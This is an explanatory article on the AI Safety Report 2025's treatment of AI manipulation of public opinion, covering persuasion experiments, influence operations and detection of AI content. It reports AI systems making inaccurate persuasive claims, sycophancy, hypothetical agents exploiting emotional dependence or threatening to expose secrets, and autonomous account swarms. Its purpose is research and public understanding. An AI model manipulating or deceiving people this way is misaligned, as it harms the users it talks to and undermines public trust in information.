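# The International AI Safety Report 2025 on AI-driven manipulation of public opinion

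## What does the 2025 report say about AI and public opinion?

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reviews the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, translating and making images. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chaired the report, 96 experts contributed, and the British government published it on 29 January 2025. Section 2.1.2, "Manipulation of public opinion", spends five pages on whether people could use such systems to change what a whole population believes.

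The report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared account of the evidence. Britain, which hosted the summit, commissioned Bengio to deliver the report, according to the government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The UK AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the text. In its press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the government said the reports of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, inspired the project.

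The International AI Safety Report 2025 summarises research and recommends no policies. Section 2.1.2, for example, ends with a list of difficulties for policymakers but makes no proposals. In *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, a set of seminar slides from Victoria University of Wellington, Alistair Knott praised the science but thought the writers had missed chances to give governments concrete advice on regulation.

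Influence operations are organised and usually covert efforts to shift opinion in a target population. They are much older than AI, but general-purpose AI systems supply material for them. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and underlie chatbots, can write the posts and articles. Other models make deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not. Fraudsters and blackmailers use the same tools, but the International AI Safety Report 2025 covers harm to individuals in the previous section and effects on society in section 2.1.2.

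The section is ambiguous because it defines "AI-generated fake content" as deceptive but then cites experiments on political messages that need not contain anything false. Knott notes in passing that manipulation can involve false content but does not have to. Fact-checks and deepfake detectors do nothing against a message that is true and well targeted.

### The argument

Propaganda campaigns used to face a strong trade-off between quality and quantity, because skilled people needed time to make convincing material. The International AI Safety Report 2025 holds that general-purpose AI removes much of this constraint, since a model can produce fluent text at almost any volume. The report calls the output extremely cheap, but the only figure it gives is more modest, a cut of up to 70% in the cost of generating content with highly reliable language models. This is a large saving, but a campaign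 still fails if nobody reads its content.

Readers often cannot tell AI-generated text from human writing, and they tend to overestimate their ability to do so. Researchers have already recorded a marked increase in AI-generated news articles.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 cites several experiments which found that AI-written political messages can change readers' opinions, in some cases as much as human writing does, and perhaps durably. In one study, people who debated an AI were as likely to agree with their opponent as people who debated a human, and the AI did better when it had the sort of personal information that people leave on social media. The report limits these findings to "experimental settings" and adds that researchers have done little to find out whether they carry over to ordinary life. More speculatively, it suggests that AI agents, systems that plan and act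 with little human oversight, might one day exploit a user's emotional dependence, feed anxieties or threaten to expose secrets. People may have few defences against such tactics because they learned their defences from dealing with other people.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 says there is no scientific consensus on how AI-driven manipulation of public opinion affects society. Its main evidence is a systematic review of research on fake news, in which only eight of 99 studies tried to measure direct effects. Those eight generally found that fake news reached limited audiences and that particular groups of users consumed most of it, which casts doubt on the older idea that it sways elections widely. The report does not conclude that the public is hard to manipulate, and eight studies would be weak evidence for that conclusion. Much of the uncertainty is not specific to AI, because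 researchers had not settled how much false information matters before AI started writing it.

Experts disagree about what limits a manipulation campaign. Some argue that the hard part is getting false content in front of people, not making it, and that because of this distribution bottleneck, better and cheaper content should change little. The International AI Safety Report 2025 cites some support for this view from research on cheapfakes, which are misleading media made without generative AI, by simple editing or a false caption. Some of that research suggests that cheapfakes do as much harm as deepfakes, which would mean that production quality does not decide a campaign's success. However, a long line of work shows that social media algorithms often favour engagement over accuracy, so a platform may distribute false content for free. The report leaves the question open.

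The International AI Safety Report 2025 also leaves a gap in the bottleneck argument. At the start of the section, it defines AI agents as systems that can, among other things, take actions on the web, but it discusses them only as persuaders. An agent that ran accounts, joined groups and replied to strangers would distribute content as well as produce it, and the bottleneck argument would need to account for how much that helps.

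The report also raises a concern about trust that does not depend on any particular lie succeeding. As AI-generated material spreads, people may come to doubt everything, including true reports. A politician caught on a real recording could then dismiss it as an AI fake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. But the report also notes that people may adjust how they judge sources, as they did with image-editing software.

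The International AI Safety Report 2025 describes several countermeasures, all of them partial. Platforms can moderate content, label misleading posts and assess the credibility of sources. According to the report, these techniques are often relatively effective at reducing the reach of misleading content. Software that looks for statistical traces of AI authorship helps somewhat, as do watermarks, which are hidden signals that developers place in AI output so that others can check its origin. However, a moderately skilled operator can usually evade watermarks.

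Any rule that lets a platform suppress false political content puts free speech at risk, because it also lets the platform suppress content that someone has wrongly judged false. Some fake-news detectors disproportionately flag AI-written text as fake even when it is truthful, and a test of seven AI-text detectors found that they often mistook writing by non-native English speakers for AI-generated text. A platform that acted on such tools automatically would silence people who had done nothing wrong.

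### Figure 2.1 and the missing evidence

Figure 2.1 shows the problem as a chain of stages, from an intent to manipulate public opinion to a possible effect on society. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had already divided the process into four stages (building a model, getting access to it, spreading the content, forming beliefs) to identify where a defender might interrupt it. The 2025 report instead uses its chain to show where knowledge is lacking.

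To discredit a minister, a campaign needs someone who wants to run it and can make the material. The material then has to reach people, and it has to change enough minds, strongly enough, to affect something such as a vote or a policy. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed, so an AI model could write a perfect smear that only forty people see.

According to the caption, evidence is strong for the technical ability to create the content but becomes sparse at later stages. The report attributes this pattern to "research gaps rather than a proven ineffectiveness of such campaigns". Researchers can quickly test in a laboratory whether readers mistake an AI-written article for a journalist's. Measuring an effect on a society is harder because researchers must know who saw the article and what those people would have believed without it, and this data is not available for covert campaigns.

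The warning is correct. Sparse evidence does not show that campaigns fail, but it doesn't support the suspicion that they are quietly succeeding either. The eight studies in the fake-news review provide some evidence about the later part of the chain, and they mostly point towards limited reach. According to the caption, effects on society can also bypass the chain. A campaign that fails in its own aims could still do damage, for example by eroding trust in information without measurably changing any individual belief.

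### The silence on elections

Section 2.1.2 has very little about voting, although the report appeared just after a year of major elections. It describes no incident from any 2024 election. Elections come up in the passage on fake-news research and in one survey, by the Pew Research Center in 2024, which found that a majority of Americans across the political spectrum were highly concerned about the use of AI to create fake information about candidates. The report notes that Americans may not be representative of the world. A more basic limit is that the survey measured concern, which can be high even if such fakes are rare.

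Timing explains only part of this. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, a month after the American presidential election. That was too early for careful studies of the vote, but they could still have mentioned known cases and marked them as unassessed. In the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) and 75 contributors had gone a little further, writing that deepfakes "are thought to have been deployed in several national elections" to defame opponents, and that the impact could be significant but there was little scientific evidence about it. The sentence named no country and had no citation. The full report omits it, perhaps because it did not meet the tighter scientific standard that Bengio announces in his foreword, and has no documented case in its place.

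### From disinformation to conversation

The interim report came out in May 2024, and a second full edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) followed in February 2026. Across the three versions, the report's judgement changed in some places and stayed the same in others. The 3 points in the row on tailoring are the percentage-point rise in persuasiveness when the AI fitted its message to the person. Studies of this kind generally measure persuasion by how far people say they agree with a statement, so the figure does not measure a change in votes.

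| | Bengio, May 2024 | Bengio, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section title | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Persuasion in experiments | Some sway over readers; equal to humans in a debate study | Equal to human writing in some studies | At least equal to non-experts; can match experts in static text |
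| Tailoring a message to the person | Little evidence of a gain | A gain in one debate study | Mixed: about 3 points in some studies, little or none in others |
| Effect outside experiments | Not well understood | No consensus | Little systematic evidence that manipulation is widespread or more effective than human work |
| Elections | Deepfakes "thought" to have played a part | A survey of American concern | No mention |

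Most of the changes between the 2024 and 2025 versions are additions. The 2025 report adds the review of 99 studies, the figure and the hopeful scenario in which society adapts. It keeps the 2024 passage on the distribution bottleneck and cheapfakes almost word for word.

The report changed more in 2026, when Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to risks at the frontier of AI capability and redefined manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast this with rational persuasion, which works by honest argument, but concede that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Under the new definition, manipulation doesn't have to involve false claims, and harm no longer requires a malicious actor. They give much more space to sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear, and to products that developers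 have tuned to hold attention, which can leave users emotionally dependent or reinforce their harmful beliefs. They attribute this partly to training, since methods that reward a model for answers people like may also reward it for manipulating them.

The report links the growing use of AI to a shift in research from the mass broadcasting of misleading content towards what happens in long conversations. At the time of writing, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year before, and tens of millions of people were using AI companion apps. The interim report had already called persuasion over several turns of dialogue an underexplored frontier, based on an experiment in which short chats with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 15–20% for up to two months.

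This shift is hard to reconcile with the argument that distribution is the bottleneck, which the 2026 report keeps. The argument still holds for the propagandist of the earlier versions, since distribution is a serious expense for a covert operator with a thousand fake accounts. It holds much less well for influence that comes from the chatbot itself, since hundreds of millions of people open a company's chatbot by choice.

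The report's assessment of real-world effects barely changed. Bengio and colleagues write that investigations by AI companies found little sign of people widely sharing material from AI-powered influence operations, and that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classed as AI-generated. Both findings include only AI use that someone detected, so they may be too low. They also give reasons to expect weaker effects outside the laboratory: people have more to lose by changing their minds when something is at stake, and they hear competing views.

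Countermeasures have not improved much. Labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective against manipulation, and people who know AI well are just as likely to be deceived as others. The trade-off for governments has changed, however. The 2025 report warned that measures against manipulation could restrict speech, whereas the 2026 report warns that they could make products less useful, since a chatbot that cannot influence anyone would be a poor teacher.

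## Can AI change people's political views?

In experiments, a single conversation with an AI model can move people's political opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. The International AI Safety Report 2025 could draw on only a few studies, all of models that are now old. Researchers have since run much larger experiments, which help explain how the persuasion works and suggest that most of the effect fades within months.

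### How a persuasion experiment works

The researchers first ask people how far they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a treatment or control group. The treatment group reads an AI-written text or chats with an AI that argues for the statement. The control group does something unrelated, such as chatting with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone then rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average, so a clear difference between their final ratings should come from the persuasion.

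If the treatment group ends at 60 and the control group at 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50, so the effect does not mean that a tenth of the people changed sides. Some researchers instead report the change in the share of people who support a policy, which is not directly comparable. A follow-up survey weeks or months later shows how much of the effect remains.

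### The older studies

Many early experiments used short texts. The review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reports that messages from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, raised Americans' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2–4%. Studies comparing models with human writers had mixed results. In one study that the 2025 report draws on, Josh Goldstein and colleagues found that propaganda written by GPT-3 changed readers' opinions nearly as much as real covert propaganda did.

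The 2025 report took its evidence on how personal information affects AI's persuasiveness from an early version of *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a debate study by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025). Each of the study's comparisons between GPT-4 and human debaters involved only about 300 people, and later experiments found a much smaller gain in persuasiveness from personal information.

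The best-known early result comes from a 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which an AI corrected false beliefs with facts and evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a later experiment with 955 people, in which the AI worked about equally well whether the researchers introduced it as an AI tool or as a human expert. The arguments themselves seem to persuade people, whoever they think is making them. A persuasive AI can therefore make the public better or worse informed, depending on what its operator wants.

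### What makes a model persuasive

In December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published a much larger test, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which compared 19 models on 707 political issues in Britain. In total, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, giving the 76,977 responses that the paper's headline figure counts as participants. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

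A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted readers' views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted views by about 3 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, but their experiments were smaller and might have missed a difference of this size.

Larger models were also more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different post-training were 3.5 points apart, a larger difference than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. However, this is only one pair of models,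 and outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed.

The researchers also trained models to persuade, with uneven results. They first had models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no clear difference. Then they built a reward model, a second AI that predicts how far a reply will change the other person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, but that of commercial models by only 0.6 points. It also made a small version of Meta's Llama, a model that anyone can download, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could do the same, and the large AI companies' safeguards would not stop it.

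Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. The researchers told some models what the person thought about the issue and why, and in some versions also gave details such as age, ideology and party. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

The content of the model's arguments made more difference. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or listen first and argue later. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points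 more persuasion.

The instruction to use facts does not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, copied it exactly and found that it made little difference to three of the four models in their first experiment. It reduced the fourth model's effect on the share of people taking the AI's side, with GPT-4.1 falling from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Facts and persuasion may still be linked, but a campaign could not rely on one prompt to exploit that link.

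### Persuasion and accuracy

AI tended to make less accurate claims in the settings where it was more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the old one but about 12.5 points less accurate. When the newer version was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%.

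The evidence suggests that the models do not persuade people by lying to them. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, false claims added nothing to persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims probably appear because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

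Accurate claims seem to work as well as false ones, which gives honest campaigners some hope but leaves careless ones with no incentive to check their facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

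### Experiments during three election campaigns

Opinions about candidates are usually harder to change than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change voters' opinions of candidates during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each participant chatted with an AI that argued for one of the two main candidates, which divided participants into two groups. The researchers then compared the two groups' preferences on a 100-point scale from one candidate to the other.

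| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups | Gap when the AI avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

These gaps combine the effects of two opposing advocates. If both were equally effective, each moved people by about half the gap, or roughly 1.5 points in the United States and 5 points elsewhere. This matters for the comparison with political advertising that Vargiu and Nai (2025) make in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study. They put advertising's effect on vote choice at less than one percentage point. On the closest measure, the share of Americans who said they would vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 points after a chat with her AI advocate, and Donald Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after a chat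 with his. Both increases are larger than the advertising effect, but not by an order of magnitude.

Americans probably moved less because they had already made up their minds. In the American data, a statistical model that relied almost entirely on people's starting preferences explained 94% of the variation in their final ones, against about 80% in Canada and Poland. This explanation fits a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue on which few voters had heard years of argument. Among the 193 participants without strong views, the gap between those whose AI argued for a yes vote and those whose AI argued for a no was 22.7 points.

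The results agree with the larger British study on two points. The AI was less persuasive when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence, as the table shows, and removing personalisation made no clear difference in Poland. The AI advocates also made some supporters more likely to say they would vote, mainly those who weren't already certain they would.

About a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. The researchers had told the models to stick to facts, and most of the models' claims were accurate. But in all three countries, the models advocating for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the models advocating for left-leaning candidates. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge may be unbalanced.

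### AI against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no statistically significant average difference between AI and human persuaders. The estimated advantage for AI was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from -0.048 to 0.093. Three months later, Chen and colleagues reported that chatbots were clearly more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Both results can be right because the studies tested different models and formats against different kinds of human persuasion.

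The pooled result comes from older models. Hölbling and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2025, and in 7 of their 12 comparisons people read a single text, often by GPT-3 or its successor GPT-3.5. The 12 results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation. When the researchers allowed for differences in model and topic, conversations did better than single texts, but 12 results are too few to confirm this.

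Almost half of the participants in the meta-analysis came from one paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). It compared conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to videos of human advocates and found no distinguishable difference in persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer models. Their immigration video, which lasted under a minute, raised the share of people supporting in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the effect was 13.6 points for the chatbots and 5.9 for the human advocate, but the human figure is weaker evidence because the video failed to play and the researchers had to adjust a result from the earlier study.

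The change from a tie to a clear lead suggests that newer models are more persuasive. But a typical chatbot in this experiment wrote 614 words, several times what an advocate can say in a minute. The experiment shows that a conversation with a chatbot is more persuasive than an advertisement, which is what a campaign manager needs to know, but it does not show that an AI argues better than a person.

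In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested that question directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had humans and AI models argue for the same British policies in the same chat window, without telling participants which they were talking to. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000.

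| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching had the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

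The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This supports the earlier finding about facts, although the restriction changed length, speed and content together. The chat window did not allow pasting, so a human campaigner with prepared answers might do better than these debaters.

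Participants could not protect themselves by spotting errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

### From opinions to actions

Changes in people's stated views are easier to measure than changes in what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which an AI asked participants to sign a real petition. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

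Across the different models and strategies, the AI's effect on opinions had no detectable correlation with its effect on signatures. Presenting facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the weakest of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI combine techniques reached 23.7. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but it won signatures mainly from people who already did.

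A campaign needs evidence to persuade an opponent, but it may need little more than a well-judged request to get a sympathiser to act. Most studies in this field measured only opinions, so they may be a poor guide to how AI could affect turnout, donations or protest.

The study of expert persuaders also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered a new bonus and detected no effect of either. People may find it much harder to vote against their own party than to give a signature or a few pence.

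### From the laboratory to an election

The participants in these studies had signed up for paid surveys and gave a political argument several minutes of attention. They were not simply waiting for their fee, since in the 707-issue study they could have left after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. But people who choose to take surveys may differ from people who would close the chat, and a voter at home has other things to do. A campaign would also have to get voters to start such conversations, which it may not be able to do.

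Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study. If the warning put them on guard, a covert campaign could be more persuasive than the experiments suggest. The conspiracy experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since presenting the AI as a human expert did not make it more persuasive. People's views of the AI's politics may matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, which tested ChatGPT on economic misconceptions, found that an AI persuades people less when they see it as biased. In a real campaign, opponents would have good reason to call a chatbot biased.

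A more serious weakness is that each voter in the election experiments heard only one advocate. In a campaign, both parties can buy the same models, and a voter who has heard both may end up roughly where they started. These experiments cannot show how much of the effect would remain after voters heard the other side. They are most informative about contests in which only one side has the AI, or in which voters know little and hear little else, as with the Massachusetts ballot measure.

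The effects also fade. In the 707-issue study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When participants in the debater study were surveyed again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues argue, fairly, that an effect lasting months cannot come only from people telling researchers what they want to hear, but 1.9 points is small. A conversation in the last week of a campaign should therefore matter much more than one held months earlier, unless repeated conversations sustain the effect, which nobody has yet tested properly.

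An AI can have a large effect on the people who talk to it but little effect on an election if few voters do so. Suppose the 2.1-point rise in the share of Americans intending to vote for Harris had turned fully into votes. If one voter in 50 had talked to her AI advocate just before polling day, and nobody had talked to Trump's, her share of the vote would have risen by about 0.04 points. If half of all voters had talked to hers, it would have risen by about one point.

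## Does false content made with AI reach people, and can it be detected?

AI has made false content far cheaper to write. But writing is often a small part of a campaign's spending, and there is little evidence that the extra content reaches many people. That may be changing, since in 2026 OpenAI caught operators using AI to get false stories into real news outlets. Tools for detecting AI-made content miss much of it and sometimes wrongly flag people's own work as AI-made.

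### What AI saves a propagandist

The International AI Safety Report 2025 takes its figure of a 70% cut in costs from *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023), which models the cost of writing short social media posts. Job adverts and press reports about Russian operations suggested that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts in that time. On average, a human-written post cost about 44 cents.

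Musser assumes that most campaigns would still pay people to check what a model writes. Using AI is then cheaper roughly when a worker can find more than one usable draft in the time it takes to write one post. A worker who can review six drafts in that time breaks even if one in six is usable. Musser did not know how many times as fast reviewing is as writing, so he sampled values between 2 and 10, and found that AI starts to save money on average when about 25% of its drafts are usable.

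At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time, so each post costs 36 cents. If a model generates drafts for a cent each, three-quarters of them are usable, and the worker reviews them six times as fast as writing posts, the cost falls to about 9 cents per usable post. Across the full ranges, a model this reliable saves about two-thirds of the writing cost, or $3 million over ten million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some states work on this scale, as Musser estimates that networks linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia each posted about 17 million tweets before the end of 2021.

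However, Musser counts only the cost of writing, and notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more. Suppose writing takes up 10% of a campaign's budget and distribution takes up the rest. Cutting the cost of writing by 70% would then save only 7% of the whole budget. If the operator spent that money on distribution, the distribution budget would grow by less than 8%. The operator could instead produce more than three times as many posts for the same money, but would have hardly any more accounts to post them from.

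### The distribution bottleneck

In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who both contributed to the 2025 report, accept that AI makes disinformation much cheaper to create. But they argue that getting it into people's feeds costs far more, and that AI does not reduce this cost.

Their main example is a hoax that used an AI-generated image that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred together, and the local fire department soon debunked it. It still caused a brief panic and affected the stock market. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute these effects to the hoaxer's blue check on Twitter, which made the account look like a news organisation, and to verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that repeated the post. An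 old photograph of a bombing could have worked just as well.

The hoax did not need AI, but it also shows that distribution can be easy. The hoaxer reached a large audience because Twitter had made verification simple to get, so how much of a bottleneck distribution is depends partly on platform rules, which can change quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that platforms like TikTok choose videos based on their content rather than who posted them, and that some synthetic videos have had tens of millions of views. An unknown account can reach people there without followers if it posts a video they want to watch.

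Russia's Internet Research Agency was well funded but distributed its content poorly. During its 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, according to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, so the operation may not have failed entirely.

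A December 2025 essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, generalizes the argument. A message's total effect depends on how many people see it and how far it moves each of them. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. For example, a message that moves 100,000 people by 1 point each has 25 times the total effect of one that moves 1,000 people by 4 points each.

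Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI out-argued champion debaters, agree that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. They add that an AI still has to get past platforms' login and verification systems to reach people there, and they expect these controls to tighten as AI becomes more powerful.

The essay's argument is a reason to worry less about AI that writes slightly better propaganda and more about AI that helps propaganda reach more people.

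### Would people share it?

The 2025 report cites an experiment by Bashardoust and colleagues (2024). Participants rated AI-written fake news as about 20% less accurate than human-written fake news, but they were willing to share both at a similar rate, about 12%. The report concludes that fabricated content "can easily go viral" whether a human or an AI wrote it.

The experiment does not support this conclusion, because it measured people's willingness to share a story and not how far the story spread. A story goes viral only if each person who shares it brings in more than one new sharer on average. If 12% of the people who see a story share it, each share has to reach more than eight new people. That reach depends on how many followers the sharer has, how the platform ranks the post and what other content is competing for attention.

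Similar sharing rates also suggest that AI-written fake news would spread about as far as human-written fake news. Judging by the review of 99 studies, fake news usually doesn't spread very far, and much of the extra AI-written content may go to people who already read a lot of it.

The report also mentions that nearly 99% of the participants failed to identify AI-generated fake news at least once. This figure counts anyone who made even one mistake, so it can be high even if people are usually right. Someone who judges ten stories with 90% accuracy has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong.

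### How AI can help with distribution

The claim that AI does not reduce distribution costs is now out of date. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. They also used it to extract usernames and format data for worksheets. These routine tasks are part of the cost of running a network of fake accounts.

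*AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), a report from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, argues that the cost of making content has fallen to almost nothing, while the ways to distribute it have grown. Much of this content is designed to rank high in search results or exploit algorithmic trends, which can help it spread.

Schroeder and colleagues, writing in Science in 2026, expect AI agents to go much further. They describe "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, work towards a shared goal and adapt to how people respond, with little human oversight. One operator could run thousands of these accounts, find receptive communities, test many versions of a message and spread the most successful ones. The accounts could also like and repeat each other's posts to make a fringe opinion look widely held. People often take their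 cues from what others seem to believe, so the apparent support could influence them even if no single post was persuasive.

The same paper describes how propaganda could reach people through chatbots. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network publishes duplicate articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The articles seem to be meant for the software that collects training data for AI models. Models trained on them might later repeat the claims to users.

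Schroeder and colleagues say the harms from swarms depend on how platforms are designed and moderated, and on how people respond. People may move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets. In the June 2026 case, operators automated parts of their work, which is still far from a swarm that runs itself.

AI can also help an existing propaganda outlet publish more. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) found that after a Russian-linked website adopted AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and the articles were about as persuasive as before. The study does not show that the site reached more people.

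*Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, describes AI helping more directly with distribution. In an operation OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles in their names. They placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda put the number of outlets at 12 and included republished articles in the total.

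The case weakens the distinction between making content and distributing it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. Good writing got the operatives past editors and gave them access to the outlets' existing audiences. OpenAI also said AI had improved the operatives' fluency and editorial ability, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes*.

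NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared the campaigns the operatives mentioned. Those that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. But fake accounts often reach very few people, so a campaign could reach more people than they do and still have a small audience. The comparison also doesn't show whether readers believed the stories. In internal reports, the operatives claimed that one false narrative had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament, but people reporting to their bosses have an incentive to exaggerate.

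### Detecting AI-made content

Text detectors look for statistical traces such as sentence length, the frequency of particular characters and how predictable the wording is. In 2023, OpenAI's detector missed about three-quarters of AI-generated text, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. Detectors have also led to false accusations against non-native English speakers, probably because people writing in a second language often use simpler and more predictable wording.

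Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose AI wrote 1% of a million posts, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the human-written posts. It would flag 9,000 AI-written posts and 49,500 human-written ones, so about 85% of the flagged posts would be human-written. A platform could still use such a tool to choose posts for closer inspection.

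Detectors for images, audio and video learn from collections of known fakes, but newer AI models may leave different traces. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. The detectors did much worse than on older test collections.

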